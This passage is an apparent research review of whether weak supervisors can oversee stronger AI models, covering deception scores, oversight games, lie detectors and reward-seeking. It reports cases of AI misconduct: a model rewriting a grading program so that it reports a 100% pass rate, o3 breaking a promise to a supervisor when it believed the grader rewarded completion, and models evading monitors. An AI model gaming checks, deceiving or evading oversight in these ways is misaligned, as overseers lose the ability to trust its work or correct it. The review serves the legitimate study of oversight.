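| **All errors in unchecked cases** | **256** | **184** |

The score more than doubles, although the larger student gets 72 fewer unchecked cases wrong. (This assumes that the conflicting goal corrects none of the copied errors.)

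Burns and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' trend, but it can't confirm it either. The 2023 experiments had no conflicting goal, so they can't show how readily a student gives up a right answer that it reached despite its supervisor.

They do show that the effect of a wide gap depends on the training method. Burns and colleagues added a loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the students copied far fewer mistakes. The method did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students.

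### Open models

Later work with open models also shows that size predicts the outcome poorly. Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B on maths answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and DeepSeek-67B on answers from DeepSeek-7B. Each student was about nine times the size of its supervisor. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, plain weak-to-strong training gave a PGR of 7% for the Llama pair and 51% for the DeepSeek pair.

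The accuracy gaps were very different, though. The published accuracies and PGRs imply that the Llama supervisor was less than 6 points below its student's ceiling and the DeepSeek supervisor about 27 points below. The DeepSeek student recovered a larger share of its gap, but the gap's size may not be the reason, because there were only two pairs and they came from different developers.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for a newer training method. A student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. But a 7-billion student also gained more from a 3-billion supervisor than a 3-billion student did from a 1.5-billion one. The size ratio is about the same in both pairs, so the gap can't be all that matters. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak supervisors, found a limit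 when the gap was wide. On science questions, making the GPT-2 supervisors more accurate did not improve students the size of GPT-2-XL or larger.

These three studies measure average performance, so they can't show where the remaining errors fall. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) come closer to showing this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. They divided the test cases by whether the supervisor was right and whether the ceiling model was right. This division is nearly the same as Yang and colleagues' map, except that it uses correctness instead of confidence.

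When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time and wrong 28.1% of the time. These cases correspond most closely to unchecked ones.

The published averages also give a rough size for this region. The supervisors scored 79.2% and the ceiling models 86.3%, and at least one of the two seems to have been right in 89.2% of cases. If so, the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right in about 10% of cases. The student's errors in this region made up about 3% of all test cases, or roughly a sixth of all its errors. Goel and colleagues average this breakdown over all 12 pairs, so it doesn't show what happens as the gap grows.

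They mainly studied how similar two models' mistakes are, beyond the overlap expected by chance from their accuracies. Students gained less from supervisors whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap. Much of the raw relationship was therefore associated with that gap.

They also compared 130 published models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. This is consistent with the 2023 result on copying, because a large model can share few mistakes with a much smaller supervisor and many with models as capable as itself. But closing the gap wouldn't make every failure visible, because equally capable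 supervisors would make some of the same mistakes. Model judges in the same study also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

### Judges miss more of a stronger model's errors

Yang and colleagues decide which cases are unchecked before looking at the student's answer. Even when a case counts as known to the supervisor under their definition, the supervisor might accept a wrong answer because it is well argued.

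Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this kind of failure without training any students. They used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models attempted about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model also judged the others' solutions without seeing the correct answers.

As the model solving the problems became more capable, the judges rejected a substantially smaller share of its wrong answers. Stronger models' errors were harder to spot, and problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since the share rejected had no consistent relationship with it.

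This rate is per error, and stronger models make fewer errors. If a weak model is wrong half the time and the judge misses 20% of its errors, 10% of its answers are unnoticed errors. If a stronger model is wrong 20% of the time and the judge misses 40% of its errors, 8% of its answers are unnoticed errors. Filtering out the answers the judge rejects therefore helps weak models most. When GPT-4o was the judge, filtering closed about three quarters of the performance gap between Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B.

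#### Oversight as a contest

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which the stronger model tried to get past its overseer: the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent; a debate in front of a judge; a contest in which a programmer tries to hide a flaw in code from a reviewer; and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape its monitor.

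The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, one for evading oversight and one for providing it. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers.

They used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general capability was 400 points above the overseer's. The results were 51.7% for the debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden flaw and 9.4% for the escape. These figures assume that the overseer works through a chain of intermediate models where that helps, and they generally fall as the gap widens further. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

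These numbers measure overall failure, so they don't distinguish overseers that lacked the knowledge to win from overseers that had it but played badly. The models were also told to evade oversight, so we can't tell from these games whether training would produce evasion.

The ratings for each role are more informative than the totals. In the debate and the escape, more capable models were better at providing oversight but hardly better at evading it, so a wider gap in those games should hurt mainly when it comes from a weaker overseer. In the coding game, more capable models won more often as the programmer, mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to get past the reviewer. Yang and colleagues' two explanations for the rising deception score differ in the same way.

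### A weak model that doesn't have to judge

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that one form of weak supervision gets worse as the capability gap widens and another gets better. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer questions honestly and others to answer deceptively, then tested how well a smaller model's scores predicted which copies were honest. The answering models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the scoring models had between 0.135 and 7 billion.

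When the small model acted as an ordinary judge and rated the quality of each answer, its ratings predicted honesty less well than random guessing if the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

The alternative is peer prediction, a method that economists developed for getting honest reports when nobody can check them. It works as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question.
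2. The small model estimates how likely one of these answers, the target, is.
3. It then reads another model's answer, the source, and estimates the target's probability again.
4. The source earns a score equal to the change in log-probability.

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \log P(\text{target})$$

If reading the source raises the target's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the source scores ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source scores about −0.7. The small model only has to work out what one answer implies about another, which it can do without having the right answer. Honest, informative answers tend to help predict what other well-informed models will say.

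Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better as the answering models became larger relative to the small model, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. Training with rewards based on a 0.135-billion-parameter model's predictions also restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost after learning to give deceptive answers.

The capability gap here is only between the answering models and the small model that scores them. The pool also includes answers from honest copies of the same large model, so a deceptive copy's answers can be compared with those of equally capable models. A human supervising a single, uniquely capable student model would have no such answers for comparison.

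Peer prediction could also reward a mistake that most of the models share, because a shared mistake predicts other models' answers well. This is a practical worry because Goel and colleagues found that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that the method rewards honesty when the other participants are honest, but their main theorems don't cover models that collude. Like the games, their experiments measure how well supervision works overall and don't separate the questions that the small model could have answered from those that it couldn't.

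### A lie detector that improves with the student

Canale sorted published scaling trends by type of risk. In these trends, deception and related risks mostly worsen as models get larger. For example, backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates) survived safety training best in the largest models. Canale lists one trend in the other direction, from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026).

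In their method, a simple classifier reads a model's internal activity and flags responses that look deceptive. An expensive, careful labeller assesses the flagged responses, and a cheap labeller assesses the rest. Both labellers are simulated. The procedure picks a lie over a truthful response about 73% of the time when the detector has missed the lie, and about 12% of the time when the detector has flagged it. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

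They used five Llama models ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies during labelling, the share of all responses that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The downward trend was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. With less sensitive detectors, it depended on a single run of the largest model. In a second family, Qwen3, the rate fell with size when the detector caught 90% or 99% of lies, but showed no significant trend at 70% or below.

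Unlike the games, this measures hidden failure, but as a rate over all responses. The share of deception that was hidden could show a different trend. With sensitive detectors, the trained models told few lies that the detector caught, so most of the remaining deception was probably hidden. A score like Yang and colleagues' might therefore have stayed high at every size while the amount of hidden deception fell by more than half.

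The overseer also kept up as the student grew. It is a lie detector that works from the larger model's internal activity, which seems to become easier to read with size. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested how often such a detector scores a random lie higher than a random truthful response. The figure rose from 98.1% at 1 billion parameters to 99.5% at 70 billion. The paper's training experiments, on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, were too noisy to show a trend in deception.

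Larger models were already less deceptive when reinforcement learning began, and the training kept each model close to its starting point, so part of the result has nothing to do with oversight during that stage. Hollinsworth and colleagues use this to explain part of the fall in deception, because the reward models were moving in the wrong direction: when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately. Of everything they measured, this is the most similar to a student learning what its supervisor cannot detect.

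The detector's advantage may not last if models learn to conceal things. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that lie detectors work better on more capable models, but that several kinds did much worse on models fine-tuned to conceal something. One of these detectors still worked well when a prompt produced the same behaviour, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the drop. Even without concealment, a detector can do badly on data unlike its training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one on a different dataset and set it to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged more than 30% of the Qwen models' truthful responses.

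### Scale can help one family and hurt another

The Llama models in the lie-detector study all came from one developer, and a trend among them may not hold in other model families. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models 40 workplace tasks with a performance target that conflicted with legal, ethical or safety rules. Each task had two versions, one that required the model to meet the target and one that only encouraged it, for 80 runs per model. Four other language models judged whether each run involved deliberate misconduct.

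| | gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | Qwen3.6, 27B to Max-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct rate, smaller model | 28.8% | 43.8% |
| Misconduct rate, larger model | 36.2% | 28.8% |
| Runs in which only the larger model misbehaved | 10 | 1 |
| Runs in which only the smaller model misbehaved | 4 | 13 |

The improvement in the Qwen family is better supported. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about once in 500 times, and one at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur almost one time in five. Both estimates treat the runs as independent, although each task contributes two runs. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview is also proprietary and may differ from the 27-billion-parameter model in more than size.

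Two cases show that greater capability can lead a model to cheat or help it avoid causing harm. In a school assessment task, the smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and found a pass rate of 71%, short of the required 85%. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the passing grade, and kept changing it until the program reported a 100% pass rate. In a medical task, the smaller Qwen model left out a scan to stay within a cost limit. The larger one recognised that the patient might need urgent surgery, ordered the scan and exceeded the limit.

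Many of the tasks had checks with loopholes, so the checks couldn't catch some of this misconduct. But Li and colleagues count misconduct whether or not a check would have caught it, and their study had no weaker supervisor, so they couldn't vary the capability gap.

### Direct evidence and analogies

A result is directly relevant to Yang and colleagues' trend if the researchers trained the student on a weaker model's labels, varied the capability gap between the two, and counted failures in cases the weaker model couldn't judge.

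| Result | What varied | Failure counted | Change as the gap or model grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, copied errors | Student size | Where the supervisor is wrong | Fell |
| Burns and colleagues, PGR | Student and supervisor size | Overall | Depended on the task |
| Goel and colleagues, breakdown of errors | Model pair, but averaged | Where the supervisor is wrong and the ceiling model right | Not reported |
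| Zhou and colleagues | Ability of solver and judge | Wrong answers that the judge accepts | Rose |
| Engels and colleagues | Difference in general ability | Overall | Rose |
| Qiu and colleagues, ordinary judge | Ratio of model sizes | Overall | Worse than guessing at 5 to 20 times |
| Qiu and colleagues, peer prediction | Ratio of model sizes | Overall | Fell |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Student size, with a detector that improved too | Undetected lies among all responses | Fell |
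| Li and colleagues | Model size, with no supervisor | Overall | Rose in one family, fell in another |

Only the copied errors meet all three conditions, and they became rarer as the student models got larger. Goel and colleagues' breakdown would also be direct evidence if they reported it separately for each pair. PGR is measured after the right kind of training, but it can't be used to tell where the errors are.

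The remaining studies offer evidence about the trend only by analogy. Zhou and colleagues' study is the closest, because it counts errors that a judge fails to notice, and it supports the worry that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. The results from the games and the ordinary judges also support this worry. However, the peer prediction and lie detector results show that a wider gap, or a larger student, need not mean more hidden failure if supervision doesn't depend on the weak model's own judgement. None of these studies measures how often a weakly supervised student abandons right answers that its supervisor couldn't have checked, which Yang and colleagues measured under a conflicting goal.

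## Can the trend be extended to students more capable than any human?

Yang and colleagues ran experiments on small models because they were worried about much more capable ones. They conclude that the trend will make AI systems harder for people to supervise reliably as the systems become more intelligent.

There is a reasonable case for extending the trend to students more capable than any human. In reward modelling, the score rose when the student was stronger and fell when the supervisor was, so it seems to depend on the gap between them. A human could then be treated as another supervisor, much weaker than the student. The score also rose under SimPO and with students from several model families. Even with a much larger sample, though, extending the trend would require assumptions about the score, the training and the supervisor that may not hold beyond human level.

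### The score has a ceiling

The deception score is a share of flips, so it can't exceed 1, and it may level off well below that. If a student knows every test case, the unchecked cases are all the cases the supervisor doesn't know, and improving the student further can't add to them. If flips fall at random, the score then settles at the share of the reference student's correct answers that the supervisor doesn't know. For example, if that share is a quarter, the score is 0.25, whether the student is slightly or vastly more capable than any human.

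If unchecked cases flip more often than other cases, the score settles higher. Let $b$ be the share of the reference student's correct answers that the supervisor doesn't know, and let unchecked cases flip $r$ times as often as the rest. For a student that knows everything,

$$\text{deception score} = \frac{rb}{1 - b + rb}$$

With $b = 0.25$, the score is 0.50 when $r$ is 3 and 0.77 when $r$ is 10. Beyond this point, the student has nothing left to learn about the test cases, so the score can rise only if there is a change in where the student errs or in which answers weak supervision gets right.

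A prediction for a much larger student depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The table below extrapolates from the reported scores of the two OPT students supervised by GPT-2-XL to a trillion-parameter student. It leaves out Mistral-7B, which is nearly the same size as OPT-6.7B.

| Assumption | Explicit conflict | Implicit conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises by the same amount each time size doubles | 1.27 | 0.71 |
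| The odds, score/(1 − score), grow by the same factor each time size doubles | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| The student knows every case, the supervisor doesn't know 25%, and $r$ stays at its value for OPT-6.7B (2.9 or 2.7) | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The straight line gives an impossible score for the explicit conflict. The second row would follow if unchecked flips and other flips each grew as a power of model size, because their ratio would then be a power law too. The third row treats the 25%, an invented figure, as the share of correct answers. That figure is at least compatible with the data, because 17% of the test cases were unchecked when Mistral-7B was the student, so GPT-2-XL can know at most 83% of them. Two points are too few to choose between these curves, and adding Mistral-7B wouldn't help much because its score differs so sharply from that of a model its own size.

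The score is a share, so even a score close to 1 could come from a few failures, and a student that never flipped would have no score. But the score also gives every flip the same weight, though a single failure by a very capable system could do far more damage than one by GPT-2.

### The distance from the experiments to the prediction

The models in the experiments had between about 0.1 and 70 billion parameters. By 2025, developers had already built much larger ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion. But the prediction concerns capability more than size. A human supervisor has no parameter count and so can't be placed on the horizontal axis, and nobody has measured what difference in parameters would correspond to the gap between a person and a student more capable than any person.

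The score also can't be computed in the cases of greatest concern. It requires correct labels to train the ceiling model and to decide which answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody will have correct labels for tasks that superhuman models can do but humans can't evaluate. They list as an open question whether scaling laws can reliably predict the errors of weakly supervised students across many orders of magnitude.

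### Why small models can mislead

A trend in small models may underestimate what happens in large ones. Suppose that a model's failures are of several kinds, and that the number of each kind grows as a power of model size $N$:

$$F(N) = \sum_r a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

On logarithmic axes, the slope of the failure curve at any model size is an average of the exponents $\alpha_r$, weighted by each kind's share of the failures at that size. As the model grows, the faster-growing kinds make up more of the total, which raises the slope. Canale proves that the slope rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never falls. If the exponents differ, a straight line fitted to small models therefore predicts too few failures in larger ones.

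The shortfall can be large. Suppose a model has $100N^{0.2} + N$ failures, where $N$ is its size relative to the smallest model. The smallest model has 101 failures, and one a hundred times larger has 351. On log-log axes, a straight line through those two points predicts about 1,200 failures at 10,000 times the smallest size, but the formula gives about 10,600. The faster-growing kind of failure, the $N$ term, makes up 1% of the smallest model's failures and 94% of the largest one's.

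Undetected failures can make the estimate worse. In a simulation with invented exponents, Canale fitted only the failures that an evaluation could detect and got an exponent of 0.91, while the long-run exponent for all failures was 1.30. Curvature accounted for 0.24 of the 0.39 difference. The other 0.15 came from leaving out deception, which the simulation assumed to be undetectable and the fastest-growing kind of failure.

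Canale's experiments on Qwen2.5 models show a similar bend. Across all model sizes, the compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed, while that needed to correct risky stated preferences grew with size with an exponent of 0.48. But the slopes between neighbouring sizes rose towards 1 among the largest models. For false answers, this bend was much weaker when Canale measured the target relative to each model's starting error.

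Canale's theorem doesn't cover failures that level off or disappear as models grow. For those, a fit to small models can overestimate failures in larger ones. Canale also notes that a count can't keep following a power law as it approaches the number of attempts. Both limits matter for the deception experiments, because unchecked flips can't outnumber the cases the supervisor doesn't know, and a student with a firm enough grasp of harmlessness might stop flipping altogether.

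#### Trends that reversed

Some trends have changed direction when researchers tested larger models. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. On its eleven winning tasks, performance fell as models grew to as many as 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the same tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the competition. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it improved throughout.

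Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In one example, the model has to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1. In their explanation, a small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized one does the easier task instead, and a large enough one can ignore the distractor. They didn't test this. The digit task was also one of the four on which PaLM kept getting worse with size, although one worked example in the prompt was enough to stop the decline.

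Helpfulness could act as a distractor in the deception experiments. A medium-sized student might learn from the helpfulness data to answer whatever the user asks, while a much larger one might learn to be helpful except where that would cause harm. The conflict would then cause fewer flips in the larger student. But a reversal might not solve the problem. On many of the tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest. Trends can also reverse for the worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that resistance to prompt injection (new instructions placed inside the model's input) improved with size and then got worse.

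Other failures barely appear in small models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour (here, writing insecure code) also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Across 13 models, severity rose with size (correlation 0.67). The smallest models showed almost no effect, and models with more than 200 billion parameters accounted for the correlation. Yang and colleagues' students are all below that size, so their experiments would have missed any change that appears only in larger models.

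The effect of model size can also reverse from one generation to the next. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, with average scores of 1.94 and 1.71. In the 3.0 generation, the larger models scored 1.46 and the smaller ones 1.53. The later difference is small, but extrapolating from the earlier generation would have given the wrong direction.

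### Would a strong enough student copy its supervisor?

Theory gives a reason to expect the trend to reverse at least once. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the 2023 experiments, but Burns and colleagues note that, with infinite data, plain training should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. The student would then repeat all of the supervisor's errors, however capable it was.

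A post on the forum site GreaterWrong (2025), also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, explains why this might happen only when the gap is very wide. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who expects grammatical sentences can't predict the typos and learns roughly what the author meant, but a much more capable reader could work out which typos the typist tends to make. Imitating a weak system precisely can take far more capability than the system has. For example, emulating an old games console takes a much more powerful computer than the console. Students only moderately stronger than their supervisors might therefore copy the supervisors' mistakes less as they improved, until they became strong enough to model those mistakes.

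The deception score could fall when this happened. In the invented example below, a student's ceiling model knows all 4,000 test cases. The supervisor gets 600 wrong and another 400 right, but with confidence below 0.75. The reference student is right on every case the supervisor gets right.

| | Student that copies a third of the errors | Student that copies all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Errors copied from the supervisor | 200 | 600 |
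| Cases the reference student gets right | 3,800 | 3,400 |
| Unchecked cases among them | 800 | 400 |
| **Deception score if flips are random** | **0.21** | **0.12** |

The second student makes three times as many errors that the supervisor can't see, yet its score is little more than half as high. The copied errors don't count as flips because the reference student makes them too. The absolute deception score wouldn't reveal the difference either, because all the errors in both columns are unchecked, so that score would be 1 for both students.

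Not all the theory predicts imitation. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, a sufficiently large student outperforms its teacher on average. Such a student learns to predict the average output of teachers of this kind, given everything the student has learned. This average is more accurate than a typical teacher because some of the teachers' random errors cancel out.

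But averaging removes only errors that vary from one teacher to another. If every teacher of that kind would make the same mistake, the student keeps it. The result is therefore more encouraging when supervisors are careless than when they share a misconception, as people often do.

### The number of labels matters too

How much a student copies also depends on how many labels it sees. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studied a teacher and a student that both use ordinary linear regression, with the same number of parameters and the same training rule. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels $m$ new examples without adding noise. The student learns only from those labels.

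If the number of labels $m$ is at least the number of parameters, the student generally recovers the teacher exactly, errors included. With fewer labels, it can reproduce the teacher in only $m$ directions. It may then improve on the teacher, depending on whether those directions carry more of the true pattern or more of the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi proved that the student outperforms the teacher only for certain intermediate values of $m$, because it learns too little from too few labels and picks up the teacher's errors from too many. Depending on the data, the student may do better over one range of $m$, over two ranges, or at every $m$ below the number of parameters.

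They also gave the student more features than the teacher, which makes it stronger in the usual sense. If labels are scarcer than features, the student improves on the teacher only within a limited range of $m$, and extra labels eventually remove the benefit. If features are scarcer, the student improves on the teacher only if it has more than a certain number of them, and extra labels then help.

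These results are for linear models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) that found a similar pattern. Beyond some point, more labels from the teacher made the student overfit to the teacher and pushed the student's advantage towards zero, even when the capability gap was still wide.

Yang and colleagues gave the student 4,000 weak labels in every main experiment except the filtering test. Their curves show the effect of changing the student while the data stay fixed, but developers may change both at once. Repeating a few pairs with, for example, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 labels would show whether the trend holds. The results should include the number of errors in cases the supervisor doesn't know, because the score can fall as copying increases.

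### People are not small language models

Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their set-up may be easier than supervising superhuman models. First, human errors may be easier to copy. Language models learn to predict human writing, so a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. GPT-4's pretraining did not specifically reward it for predicting a small language model's mistakes. A student trained by human supervisors might therefore reach the imitation stage with a smaller capability gap or fewer labels than the experiments suggest.

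The other difference is that today's students were trained on human text about most of the tasks. Mistral-7B's training data probably included many explanations of why stealing electricity is dangerous and illegal, so GPT-2's labels only had to bring out something Mistral-7B had already learned. A superhuman model may face questions nobody has written about, such as whether an unfamiliar chemical process has a dangerous side effect. It might have worked out the answer itself, but Burns and colleagues suspect that this kind of knowledge is harder to draw out with weak labels.

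"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports one encouraging result, in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The student became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, although it had never seen the correct categories during pretraining. But people also recognise everyday objects well, so the experiment doesn't test a student beyond human ability.

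Burns and colleagues also suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. The labels would then contain human errors, but adults could still supply the correct answers. For the deception score, the children would also have to rate their confidence in each answer.

Human supervisors have advantages too. GPT-2 outputs a confidence after reading the two responses once, while a person can spend a day on a hard case, ask a specialist or decline to label it. The set of cases a person can settle under time pressure is very different from the set a well-equipped team can settle, and the experiments don't show which set to use.

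### Training that teaches models about their graders

Yang and colleagues also trained their models entirely offline, whereas frontier developers now rely heavily on online reinforcement learning, often with an automated grader scoring the model's attempts. This training may teach a model to pursue whatever the grader rewards, even when the developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

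They changed what the model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. In their test of honesty, they did this in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped.
2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish.
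3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested whose preferences the model followed on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, using four versions of the model and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their preferences among those three changed much less. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on others.

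The versions come from a single run, so the change is an effect of training and not of parameter count, and a plot of misbehaviour against model size would not show it. The same is true of another of their results. An open model with 120 billion parameters became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

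This is closer to the strategic behaviour that Yang and colleagues feared than anything in their own experiments, because the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like this might also behave worse on tasks it believed the grader couldn't judge. Højmark and colleagues didn't test this, because they changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards without changing its beliefs about what the grader can assess. They also didn't vary the capability gap between the model and its grader. A direct test could use the same method with documents that describe the grader as reliable on one kind of task and easily fooled on another.

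### Checks that work whatever the gap

The unchecked region depends on what a supervisor can verify, and some tools let a supervisor verify much more. A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It can be far less capable than whoever wrote the proof, because checking the steps doesn't require finding the proof or understanding why it works. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and computers checked formal versions of some of the proofs. A person can rely on a checked proof without being able to find or follow it.

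For these cases, the unchecked region doesn't grow as the student becomes more capable. Suppose a student knows every case and its supervisor doesn't know 25% of them. If a tool settles four fifths of those, the unchecked region shrinks to 5% and stays there however capable the student becomes. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem would pass.

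Partial checks are less dependable. Unit tests run a program only on selected inputs, so a model can pass them with code that fails on other inputs, and a model that pursues its grader's approval has a reason to write such code. Harmlessness is even harder to check this way, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmless answer that a computer could apply to a request like the one about stealing electricity. Yang and colleagues' main dataset consists of such requests.

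Mathematics could still provide a test of their prediction. Researchers could have human supervisors judge AI-written proofs without a proof checker, train a strong student model on those judgements, and then use the checker to find the errors the supervisors missed. The checker would supply correct labels for problems beyond the supervisors' ability, which no experiment on harmlessness can do. Adding a conflicting goal, such as a reward for proofs that readers find convincing, would show whether the student gives up correctness mainly where its supervisors can't detect errors.
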